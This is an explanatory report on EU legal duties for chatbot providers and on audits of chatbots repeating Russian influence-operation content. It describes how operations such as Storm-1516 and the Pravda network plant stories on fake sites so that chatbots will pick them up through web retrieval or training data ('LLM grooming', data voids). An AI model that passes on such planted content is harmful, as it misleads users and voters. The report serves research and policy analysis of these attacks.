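# Disinformation duties for general-purpose AI model providers under the EU Digital Services Act and AI Act

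## Which laws and which companies are involved when a chatbot repeats propaganda?

European Union law has no single rule about chatbots that repeat disinformation. The duties of the companies that build and run them come from the 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online intermediaries such as social networks and search engines; the 2024 AI Act; and the sanctions that the EU imposed on Russian state media after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The sanctions and the DSA are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so applying them to a chatbot takes some interpretation. Much of the practical detail is in three voluntary codes.

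Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive or to gain. The EU distinguishes it from misinformation, which ObsDefClim (2026), a French paper on climate disinformation, describes as false or misleading content that people pass on without meaning harm, even if harm follows. An influence operation is a coordinated, often covert effort by a state or its proxies to shape opinion; EU bodies call this "foreign information manipulation and interference". The distinction between disinformation and misinformation depends on intent, so it is hard to apply to chatbots. The people who plant a story mean to deceive, but the chatbot that repeats it does not, and usually neither does the company that runs it.

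### One planted story

Someone registered the domain of a site called EUInfo on 17 March 2026. The next day the site published an article titled "Merz's new DOOMSDAY Plane", which claimed that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had bought a used Boeing 747 and begun using $550 million of public money to convert it into a refuge from nuclear war. An account on X linked to the article the same day and added a video. Tereszcuk (2026), in *Fact Check* for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, found no other outlet reporting the story. The byline was the name of a real *Le Monde* reporter who had no other article on the site, and a detection tool gave the video a score of 99.9% for likely AI generation.

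Within weeks, a chatbot was repeating the story. In April 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral. When the testers asked about the plane, Le Chat confirmed the purchase and cited EUInfo, both when the question took the story for granted and when it was neutral (Blachez, 2026, *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*).

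NewsGuard attributes the story to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation that creates fake news sites to accuse European leaders of corruption. VIGINUM, the French state agency that tracks foreign digital interference, says Storm-1516 has been active since at least August 2023 and analysed 77 of its operations up to March 2025. EUInfo was one of its many disposable sites. In the same test, Le Chat repeated another Storm-1516 story, about a typhus outbreak on the French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, this time citing a page from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites.

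The citation shows that the story reached the answer through retrieval, in which the chatbot searches the web when a user asks a question and writes its answer from the pages it finds. The free version of Le Chat can do this. The page was only weeks old, so the story was almost certainly not in the model's training data. Answers like this are the exception. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that six popular chatbots debunked state-backed falsehoods about three-quarters of the time.

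### Four deployments

Le Chat is one company's product, but the same story could reach readers through quite different arrangements. In each of the four hypothetical cases below, a reader asks whether Merz really bought the plane.

- (A) The reader asks ChatGPT, a chatbot with web search that the Commission has placed under the DSA's strictest duties. The search turns up the EUInfo article, and the answer cites it.
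- (B) The reader asks a chatbot on a newspaper publisher's website. The publisher pays an AI company for access to a model and has written its own instructions for it. It has also decided which pages the chatbot may draw on, and has left the open web switched on.
- (C) The reader asks an assistant from a small software firm. The firm downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to use, and trained it further on text from the web. The EUInfo article was in that text. There is no live search, and the story now sits in the model itself.
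- (D) The reader sees the video on a social network and asks the network's built-in AI assistant, as users of X can ask Grok. The assistant draws on other posts as well as on web pages, and many of those posts repeat the claim.

The reader sees much the same sentence in each case, but the planted article reached the chatbot by a different route, and a different set of companies could have kept it out.

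### Who stands between the planted article and the reader

The AI Act names three of the roles involved. A model provider, such as OpenAI or Mistral, develops a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, and places it on the EU market. A downstream provider builds its own AI system, the product people use, such as a chatbot or an app, on another company's model. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. A press office that drafts its briefings with a chatbot is therefore a deployer, while a voter who asks the same chatbot about Merz at home is only a user. The DSA adds a fourth role, the platform, which is a service where users share content with the public. A platform becomes involved when someone posts the chatbot's answer there.

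One company often holds several of these roles. In A, OpenAI developed the model, built the chatbot and runs the service. The publisher in B is a downstream provider, and also a deployer once it runs the chatbot for its readers. The model provider is its supplier and may never see any of the conversations. The small firm in C is a downstream provider whose supplier may not know it exists, and it might count as a model provider itself because it has changed the model. The network in D is primarily a platform, and it may have developed the assistant's model in-house or bought it from another company.

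### Why EU law separates model, system and service

*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) describes AI models as the technological foundation and AI systems as the applications built on them. It gives the example of ChatGPT, which adds a user interface, moderation tools and specific workflows to a model. The AI Act defines models and systems separately and gives each its own duties. A general-purpose model is trained on large amounts of data through self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels) and can perform a wide range of tasks. A system is a machine-based product that operates with some autonomy and turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, content or recommendations.

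The French Ministry of Armed Forces told NewsGuard that its staff would use a customised version of Mistral's Le Chat Enterprise with no access to the internet. Nobody can plant a story in that chatbot by publishing a web page for it to find, as they can with Mistral's public chatbot. A law that covered only models would miss this difference. If the law instead covered only systems, every small downstream firm would have to test a model that it did not make and, in most cases, cannot inspect.

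The DSA covers a third object, the service. How the DSA applies depends on what the public can do with a product and how many people use it. An assistant with two thousand users and one with fifty million may run on the same model and give the same wrong answer about Merz, but only the larger one is likely to affect an election.

Kuenzler and Schmid point out that a company that builds its own model into its own product must meet the AI Act's duties for both models and systems, plus the DSA's duties if the product is a designated service. These categories also determine who supervises. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office, the Commission department in charge of general-purpose models, also supervises any system whose provider made the underlying model and any system inside a designated service.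 National authorities supervise most other systems.

The drawback of separating models from systems is that the AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose AI apply to the model, while the Merz story got into Le Chat through retrieval, a feature of the system.

### The three bodies of law

The DSA governs companies that carry, host or help people find other people's content. All of them have some basic duties, but the strictest apply to designated services, which are platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally listed. These services must assess and reduce the systemic risks that stem from their service and its algorithms. The risks named in the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors,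 electoral processes and public security. ChatGPT joined the list on 31 August 2026, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) attributes its designation to its search function. ChatGPT is one of 28 designated services and the first generative AI service among them, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

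Kuenzler and Schmid write that the AI Act's requirements mostly apply before a system reaches the market, while the DSA's deal with content already in circulation. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's list of these risks includes harmful manipulation, cyber offence and loss of control. Separate rules require chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and require labels on deepfakes, which are images, audio or video generated or altered with AI. The Act also bans some systems, including certain ones that manipulate people in harmful ways.

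The sanctions are the bluntest of the three. Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned the broadcasting of RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets, and it has since added others. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, found in 2026 that most of the chatbots it tested still gave users content from sanctioned outlets (The Insider, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda*, 2026; Euronews, *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). EU sanctions also cover organisations that aren't broadcasters, such as the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda body that Yevgeny Prigozhin set up. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of research by the British think tank Demos, describes a Mistral model that endorsed a false claim about Ukrainian officials and cited the foundation.

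### Most disinformation is lawful

No EU law forbids lying in general, and freedom of expression protects a good deal of false speech. Some falsehoods are illegal because they also defraud or defame someone or incite hatred. The plane story accuses a named man of misusing public money, so Merz might have a claim under German defamation law. The typhus story defames nobody, and a website that publishes it breaks no general EU rule.

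The DSA and the AI Act therefore oblige some companies to manage risk, rather than to remove each falsehood. A designated service must examine how its design and algorithms could damage elections or public debate, then take reasonable steps in response. A provider of one of the most advanced models must examine, among other things, whether the model could be used to manipulate people on a large scale. A company can do all this properly and still have a chatbot that sometimes repeats the plane story, while a company whose chatbot got Merz right may be in breach because it never examined the risk. This approach spares officials from ruling on the truth of millions of separate answers, but it also means that a reader who got a false answer cannot simply point to it as the violation.

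The sanctions, by contrast, depend on the source of an item, regardless of whether it is true. The broadcasting ban covers an accurate weather forecast from RT but not a fabricated story on an unlisted site. Because a new site can start publishing a day after it is registered, there will always be sites that have not yet been listed.

### Three codes with similar names

Companies can sign three EU codes relevant to this subject. Two have "Code of Practice" in their titles, and the third did until 2025.

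Model providers sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (GPAI Code), which dates from July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories that provide the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must always assess four specific risks, including harmful manipulation.

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation (the Disinformation Code) belongs to the DSA. It began in 2018 as a self-regulatory Code of Practice and got its current name in 2025, when the Commission and the national regulators recognised it under the DSA. Its signatories are mainly platforms, search engines, advertising businesses and fact-checkers. X, where the link to the Merz article appeared, left the code in 2023.

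The Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content, or Transparency Code, falls under the AI Act's labelling rules, and the Commission's first list of signatories includes more than 180 organisations. It covers where content comes from, so it would apply to the AI-made video of Merz's plane but not to the question of whether the plane exists. Signing is optional, but the law firm WSGR advises that companies that don't sign should be able to explain and document how their own measures satisfy the Act.

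### When each set of rules began to apply

| Date | Regime | What began to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2022 | Sanctions | Ban on broadcasting RT and Sputnik in the EU |
| August 2023 | DSA | Strictest duties, for the first designated services |
| 17 February 2024 | DSA | General duties, for all online intermediaries |
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act | Bans on certain practices, including some forms of manipulation |
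| 1 July 2025 | DSA | Disinformation Code takes effect as a DSA code of conduct |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | AI Office can enforce those duties; labelling rules start |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act | Machine-readable marking, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| January 2027 | DSA | Deadline for ChatGPT to meet the duties of a designated service |

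The AI Act's model duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but according to WSGR, models already on the market before then generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Two chatbots on sale today can therefore be under different rules because one runs on an older model.

When NewsGuard recorded Le Chat's answer about the plane in April 2026, the sanctions and the DSA's general duties were already in force. The AI Office could not yet enforce the model duties, the labelling rules did not yet apply, and the Commission had not designated any generative AI service.

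## How often do chatbots repeat influence-operation content, and how does it get in?

Le Chat's answer about Merz's plane is a single example, but researchers have put thousands of similar questions to chatbots. Their headline figures for how often chatbots repeat propaganda range from 5% to about 70%, mostly because they chose different questions and counted different things as repeating. The largest study found a rate below 10%, even for questions about narratives that the Kremlin is actively pushing. The rate is much higher for invented stories that no reputable outlet has covered.

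### The Pravda network

Much of this research began with a group of websites that VIGINUM exposed in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Researchers now usually call it the Pravda network, though it is separate from Pravda.ru. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network started in April 2022, and VIGINUM traced its administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By early 2025 the network had about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. Some carry the names of Ukrainian cities, about 70 target Europe, including in less widely spoken languages such as Irish, and others focus on themes such as NATO (NATO.news-pravda.com).

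The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages, so one claim seems to come from many separate outlets. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted roughly 20,000 articles every two days, or about 3.6 million a year, and considered this an underestimate because its sample left out some of the busiest sites. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, put the 2025 output at 6.3 million articles, which together repeated 115 false claims.

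Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, against an estimated 14.4 million for RT, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The small audience led the American Sunlight Project to suggest in February 2025 that the content was intended for software. It used the term "LLM grooming", after the large language models that run chatbots, for publishing a narrative in bulk so that AI models will pick it up and reproduce it. A month earlier John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, had told a roundtable there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

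Dougan's remark is evidence of ambition, but he has an interest in sounding effective. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets. Automated republishing is cheap, so the number of articles is weak evidence of what the operators expect from them.

### Training data and retrieval

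A planted article can reach an answer through the model's training or through a live web search.

Developers train models on very large collections of text, much of it copied from the public web by automated crawlers. During training, the model adjusts its parameters to better predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a claim recurs on thousands of pages, the model becomes more likely to produce it and can do so without internet access, as in case C. The answer has no link showing where the claim came from, and the claim stays in the model until someone retrains it.

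There is good evidence that state media in general shape models this way. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) documents 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of web text. Waight et al. (2026) showed in *Nature* that governments can affect AI systems they don't regulate by influencing the text the models learn from. Models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English, and the pattern was similar for other countries with little media freedom. One co-author later tested newer models and posted the results on the site solomonmg. When given half of a phrase from Chinese state-coordinated media, these models completed it far more often than the models in the paper had.

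Those results concern whole national media systems, and none of the audits below isolates a similar effect for the Pravda network. One plausible route into chatbots is Wikipedia, which developers commonly use as training text. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) traced links to Pravda sites there. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a filter that removes Russian state propaganda from the data before training, a step its developers believed no one had taken before. Training data can also help counter propaganda. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

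For a recent story, retrieval matters more, and the answer depends heavily on which pages rank well in the chatbot's search. According to VIGINUM, the Pravda sites use search engine optimisation to rank higher. They also face less competition because, according to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a US think tank, leading newspapers in democracies usually sit behind paywalls or block AI crawlers, while Russian and Chinese state media are free to read. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that audits algorithms, told NewsGuard that even critical press coverage of Pravda sites could lift them in search rankings, which reward pages that others link to.

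Blocking the sites keeps out only some of this content. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda pages in March 2025, it began citing the Pravda network's posts on VK, a Russian social network, according to The Decoder. *SWARM* (2026) collected 2,183 documents that four search engines returned for queries on pro-Kremlin narratives, in nine languages, and had people label which ones supported the narrative. A list of known propaganda outlets missed most of the supporting documents, because many were on mainstream sites that no blocklist includes.

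The Global Disinformation Index, which tracks online disinformation, tested a blocklist on Anthropic's Claude in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Excluding 191 sites from Claude's searches cut their appearances from 30 of 34 answers to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely changed (10 against 13 of 34), though the sample was too small to be conclusive.

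### Data voids

A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else there is. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem for search engines in 2019. Chatbots with web search have the same problem and may make it worse, because a fluent paragraph lacks the warning that readers get from seeing a page of links to unfamiliar sites.

The false claim that Merz bought a plane is a clear example. No other outlet reported the purchase, so a search could return little except EUInfo. Denials are rare too, because journalists don't normally write about purchases that didn't happen. A fact-check starts to fill the gap, but only after the story is out.

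Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids, or shortages of good sources, as a rival explanation to grooming. They reason that if the Pravda network had groomed the models, its sites should appear in answers to all sorts of questions, whereas if data voids are the cause, they should appear mainly in answers on obscure points. They tested this in April 2025, a month after NewsGuard published a much more alarming result.

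### A third of answers, or one in twenty

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. Testers asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways: an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" request of the kind a propagandist might make, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. The published examples are in English. Analysts judged that 33.55% of the 450 answers repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% gave no real answer. When asked why Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's network Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim as fact. Fifty-six answers linked to false Pravda stories.

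Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 English prompts. They ran each prompt four times on each chatbot from both Manchester and Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three dealt with broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five closely followed details found only in Pravda stories. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Based on the published percentages, 14 of those came from Gemini. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), almost all from Copilot.

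The two teams tested partly the same claims, but one result is more than six times the other. They tested different products and scored the answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted it only if it confirmed the claim. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts and for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard calls leading and malign prompts "a feature, not a bug", because some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe or to produce propaganda. Some people do, but a malign prompt measures how easily a propagandist can get propaganda written, so an average that includes such prompts doesn't show how chatbots answer a voter who asks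 whether a story is true.

All 34 links to Pravda came in response to the NewsGuard prompts or to the narrow prompts that matched Pravda stories. Prompts about broad, widely debunked claims produced essentially none. This is good evidence that the chatbots had not broadly absorbed Kremlin claims, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation. A network that publishes on points nobody else covers would produce the same pattern, and Storm-1516 creates its own data voids by inventing events. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a void artificially. They also tested chatbots with live search, which makes it hard to tell what the models had learned in training.

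The distinction still affects who can address the problem. If training data were the main cause, the model's developer would have to fix it. If data voids are, the company that runs the search can help, for instance by warning users when a topic has few reliable sources, and news organisations can help by publishing on neglected subjects.

### How much the wording matters

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, measured how the wording of a question affects chatbots' use of Russian state-attributed sources. The ISD team put 300 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The queries covered five subjects related to the war in Ukraine, each with a neutral question, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded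 material to support a fixed view. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones, and in 18% overall. Language made little difference. Such sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German.

Malign prompts do not always make a chatbot more likely to repeat influence-operation content. When Marchl and colleagues tested the free version of Claude in April 2026, it repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to typical users' prompts and 2 of 10 answers to malign ones. It repeated pro-Iranian claims in 4 of 20 answers to typical prompts and in none of its answers to malign ones, perhaps because a model can more easily recognise an openly manipulative request.

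Because the sample is very small, the 95% confidence interval around the 15% rate (3 in 20) runs from about 3% to 38%. NewsGuard presented the result as a sharp deterioration because Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources on only 4% of similar prompts in earlier audits. The difference could reflect a real decline or an unlucky draw of ten claims.

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question, so an auditor who asks only once will miss the variation. GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. The model sometimes said there was no evidence, sometimes reported Moscow's claim, with or without a caution, and sometimes stated the capture as fact.

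### Citing a source and endorsing a claim

ISD's 18% figure is based on sources, and most of ISD's questions contained no planted falsehood. An answer that quoted the Russian foreign ministry to explain Moscow's position would count the same as one that relied on RT for a fabricated atrocity. Reporters Without Borders also looked at sources in its test of sanctioned outlets. Only two links in the ISD sample came from the Pravda network, compared with NewsGuard's 56 answers. This suggests that Pravda sites appear mostly when someone asks about the particular stories they carry.

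A chatbot can link to a propaganda site in an answer that rejects the propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links in 34 answers, four of which used them to support a false claim. But only one of the other 30 identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting links can also miss cases. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched the web without leaving citations, so GDI's analysts had to work out the sources from the text.

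In a July 2026 study, Demos took 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice and put them to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral in English, French and German (Nilsson-Julien, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Euronews). In 16.6% of answers, the model endorsed the foundation's story or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. A further 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. The failure rate is therefore 16.6%, or 47.5% if answers that omit the sanctions also count as failures.

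The companies objected to the choice of models. OpenAI said that the tested model, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and had been available only through its API, the interface developers use, and not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished between a raw model and its finished product. The objection is fair in case A, where the reader uses ChatGPT, but much weaker in case B, where the publisher buys access to a model through an API and builds the rest of the product itself.

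### Chosen gaps and broad samples

The highest repetition rates come from the audit with the most adversarial questions. In October 2026, GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets have barely covered. Each model gave 128 answers on false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of these answers and Mistral in 71%.

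"Repeated" here includes answers that went on to question the claim. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%. Claude presented it as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all 128 answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34%). So on questions chosen to be difficult, Mistral endorsed the false claim about as often as NewsGuard's ten chatbots repeated one in 2025.

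Greene and Shapiro instead tested at scale. Their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), criticises earlier work for using few questions, choosing them opaquely and ignoring random variation in the answers. Their system generates questions automatically from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model.

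The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. According to the summary in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), answers aligned with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time when the question was about such a narrative, and even less often for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When a model gave the Kremlin's view, the answer cast doubt on it more than half the time. No model was best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with them.

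This is the best available estimate of the general rate, and it should replace the 33% figure in most discussions. But an average over thousands of questions can be low even when the rate on a few of them is high, and planted stories are designed to produce high rates on a few questions. So GDI's result is compatible with Greene and Shapiro's.

| Audit | Questions | What the figure counts | Result |
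|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims in innocent, leading and malign wording | Claim repeated, even with a caveat | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts on Pravda claims, some widely debunked | Claim confirmed | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Five subjects connected with the war in Ukraine | Russian state-attributed source cited | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 narratives from a sanctioned organisation | Story endorsed or treated as legitimate | 16.6% |
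| GDI, October 2026 | Chosen data voids | Claim repeated, even if then contradicted | 70–71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 generated questions | Answer aligned with a Kremlin narrative, on propaganda topics | Under 10% |

### One chatbot, two results

Imagine a chatbot whose behaviour never changes. The figures below are invented, though in the range that the audits report.

| Type of claim | States it as true | Reports it without refuting it | Refutes it or leaves it out |
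|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked | 3% | 9% | 88% |
| Data void | 25% | 45% | 30% |

One auditor asks 1,000 questions, 900 about widely debunked claims and 100 about data voids, and counts only answers that state the claim as true. The auditor finds 27 failures in the first group and 25 in the second, and reports a rate of 5%. A second auditor asks 100 questions, all about data voids, and counts every answer that passes the claim on without refuting it. This adds 45 answers to the 25 that state the claim as true, for a rate of 70%.

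The first auditor would have reported 108 plus 70 failures in 1,000, or 18%, using the second auditor's scoring, and the second would have reported 25% using the first's. Differences in topics and scoring each explain part of the gap, and their effects multiply.

The rate also depends on how often chatbots refuse to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), a repost of NewsGuard's own summary, gives the rate for controversial news topics as 35% in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Counting only answered questions, the 2024 rate was already about 26%, so roughly half of the apparent rise came from chatbots no longer refusing. The next full round, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims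 in the news and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Those claims came from the news in general, so this figure is not an update of the 33% for the Pravda network.

No audit measures false answers as a share of all the questions people actually ask, which is the most important denominator. Suppose that one question in 10,000 falls into a data void and that the hypothetical chatbot above answers it. The rate of false answers across all questions is then 0.0025%. If 45 million people, the DSA's threshold for a designated service, each ask ten questions a month, the chatbot still gives about 11,000 false answers every month.

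### What the audits leave out

Only AI companies know how often users ask such questions. Google told NPR that the queries in its test were "rare" and not representative of normal use. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots.

Most audits also don't compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use. NPR did, testing 15 narratives from Russia, China and Iran with a neutral and a leading question in English for each. It counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the false claims.

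The audits also cover a narrow set of products. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) reports that virtually all systematic bias audits have tested commercial models with safety training, and few have looked at open-weight models. There is therefore little evidence on how often the small firm's assistant in case C would repeat the Merz story. Smaller languages are another gap, since even the ISD audit used five of the largest in Europe. Greene and Shapiro, working with the University of Pennsylvania, found that every major commercial model answered questions about voting in the 2026 US elections much worse in Spanish than in English.

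The main limitation of the audits is that they scored only text. None measured whether anyone believed an answer, remembered it or voted differently because of it. Some research on propaganda in general gives reason for concern. *SWARM* cites a 2023 study by Krishnarajan and Tolstrup in which sustained exposure to pro-Kremlin narratives increased support for the invasion of Ukraine. A single wrong chatbot answer is much less exposure, although readers may trust it more than they would an unfamiliar website. Caveats may not help much if they come late. In NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and gave no caveat until the sixth paragraph.

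The evidence on elections is even thinner. Before Armenia's parliamentary vote in 2026, three pro-Russian operations, the Pravda network, Storm-1516 and Overload, spread material against Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan. The Finnish company CheckFirst traced the campaign in its report *Noise without effect*, but did not test chatbots.

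## Is a chatbot covered by the Digital Services Act?

The DSA has no category for chatbots, so it applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot fits a category written for companies that handle other people's content. In August 2026 the Commission decided that ChatGPT qualifies as an online search engine because it can search the web. Lawyers still disagree about whether the decision covers everything ChatGPT does or only answers that draw on a web search.

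### Hosting services and online platforms

The Digital Services Act covers three kinds of "intermediary services". A mere conduit, such as a broadband provider, transmits data. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. A hosting service, such as cloud storage, stores information that users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes the stored information available to the public.

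A chatbot does more than transmit data or keep temporary copies, so the remaining category is hosting, which means storing information that users provide. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) distinguishes users' inputs to ChatGPT from its answers. The answers don't qualify because users don't provide them. Philipp Hacker and colleagues made the same point in 2023, citing the EU Court of Justice's eBay ruling. Under that ruling, a host can lose its status by promoting its users' offers. A company whose model writes the text is even further from neutral storage.

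Prompts come closer to the definition of hosting. Users type them, and OpenAI stores them so that people can return to a conversation, so Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that ChatGPT hosts them. OpenAI seems to accept at least part of this, since its help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* links to a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which applies to hosting services. But treating prompts as hosted content does little about disinformation, because the false claim is in the answer, as when a user asks about Merz's plane.

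The case for calling ChatGPT an online platform rests mainly on custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and documents and can publish for any registered user to find. A propagandist could load one with Storm-1516 articles, and OpenAI would then be making a user's material available to the public, much as a social network does. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that custom GPTs meet the platform definition in most cases. They don't know how many people use custom GPTs, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether these alone would reach 45 million EU users.

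Ordinary conversations don't make a chatbot a platform under the Act. ChatGPT users can share a conversation through a link, but other users can't find it by browsing or searching. Meta has shown some users' chatbot conversations publicly, and Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this could make its chatbot a platform.

### The definition of a search engine

Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users "input queries in order to perform searches of, in principle, all websites". The query can be on any subject and in any form, including a phrase or a voice request, and the service must return "results in any format" in which the user can find related information.

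Much of this definition easily fits a chatbot with web search. A question is a query, and "any format" is broad enough to include a paragraph. The definition requires a service to search all websites only "in principle", so ChatGPT's incomplete coverage doesn't rule it out. ChatGPT relies on outside search providers and on material that partners supply directly, and publishers can opt out. Google Search is clearly a search engine, and its coverage is incomplete too. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

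Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this reading. It describes a chatbot that "performs searches of, in principle, all websites", adds the results to its existing knowledge and uses both to "generate a single output that combines different sources of information". According to the recital, such a system may be used to provide an online search engine. Recitals aren't binding on their own, and this one belongs to a different law from the DSA. Still, it shows that when EU legislators considered the question after ChatGPT's release, they expected the search-engine category to cover chatbots of this kind.

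The hard part of the definition is its first requirement, that a search engine be an intermediary service, because the Act doesn't specify which of the three kinds it belongs to. Lorente and Gardhouse place search engines among hosting services, because they store users' queries to improve and personalise results. During drafting, the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to list search engines separately and give them the same protection from liability as caching services, but the final text left this out. Lorente and Gardhouse infer that legislators meant search engines to fit an existing category. The omission could equally mean that the legislators failed to agree and left the question open. This uncertainty hardly matters for Google, because the Act names search engines and sets duties for them. It matters more for a chatbot, because a critic can accept that ChatGPT searches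 the web and still deny that it is an intermediary.

### The argument before the decision

The question became urgent in October 2025, when OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's year-old search feature had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the previous six months.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (February 2026) argued for designating ChatGPT as a search engine. It proposed a functional test that classifies a service by what it does for users, whatever technology it uses. People ask ChatGPT things they would once have asked Google, and it reads the web pages for them. The Commission had already taken a similar "functional approach" to deciding who counted as the provider when it fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025. No court had yet applied Article 3(j) to generative AI.

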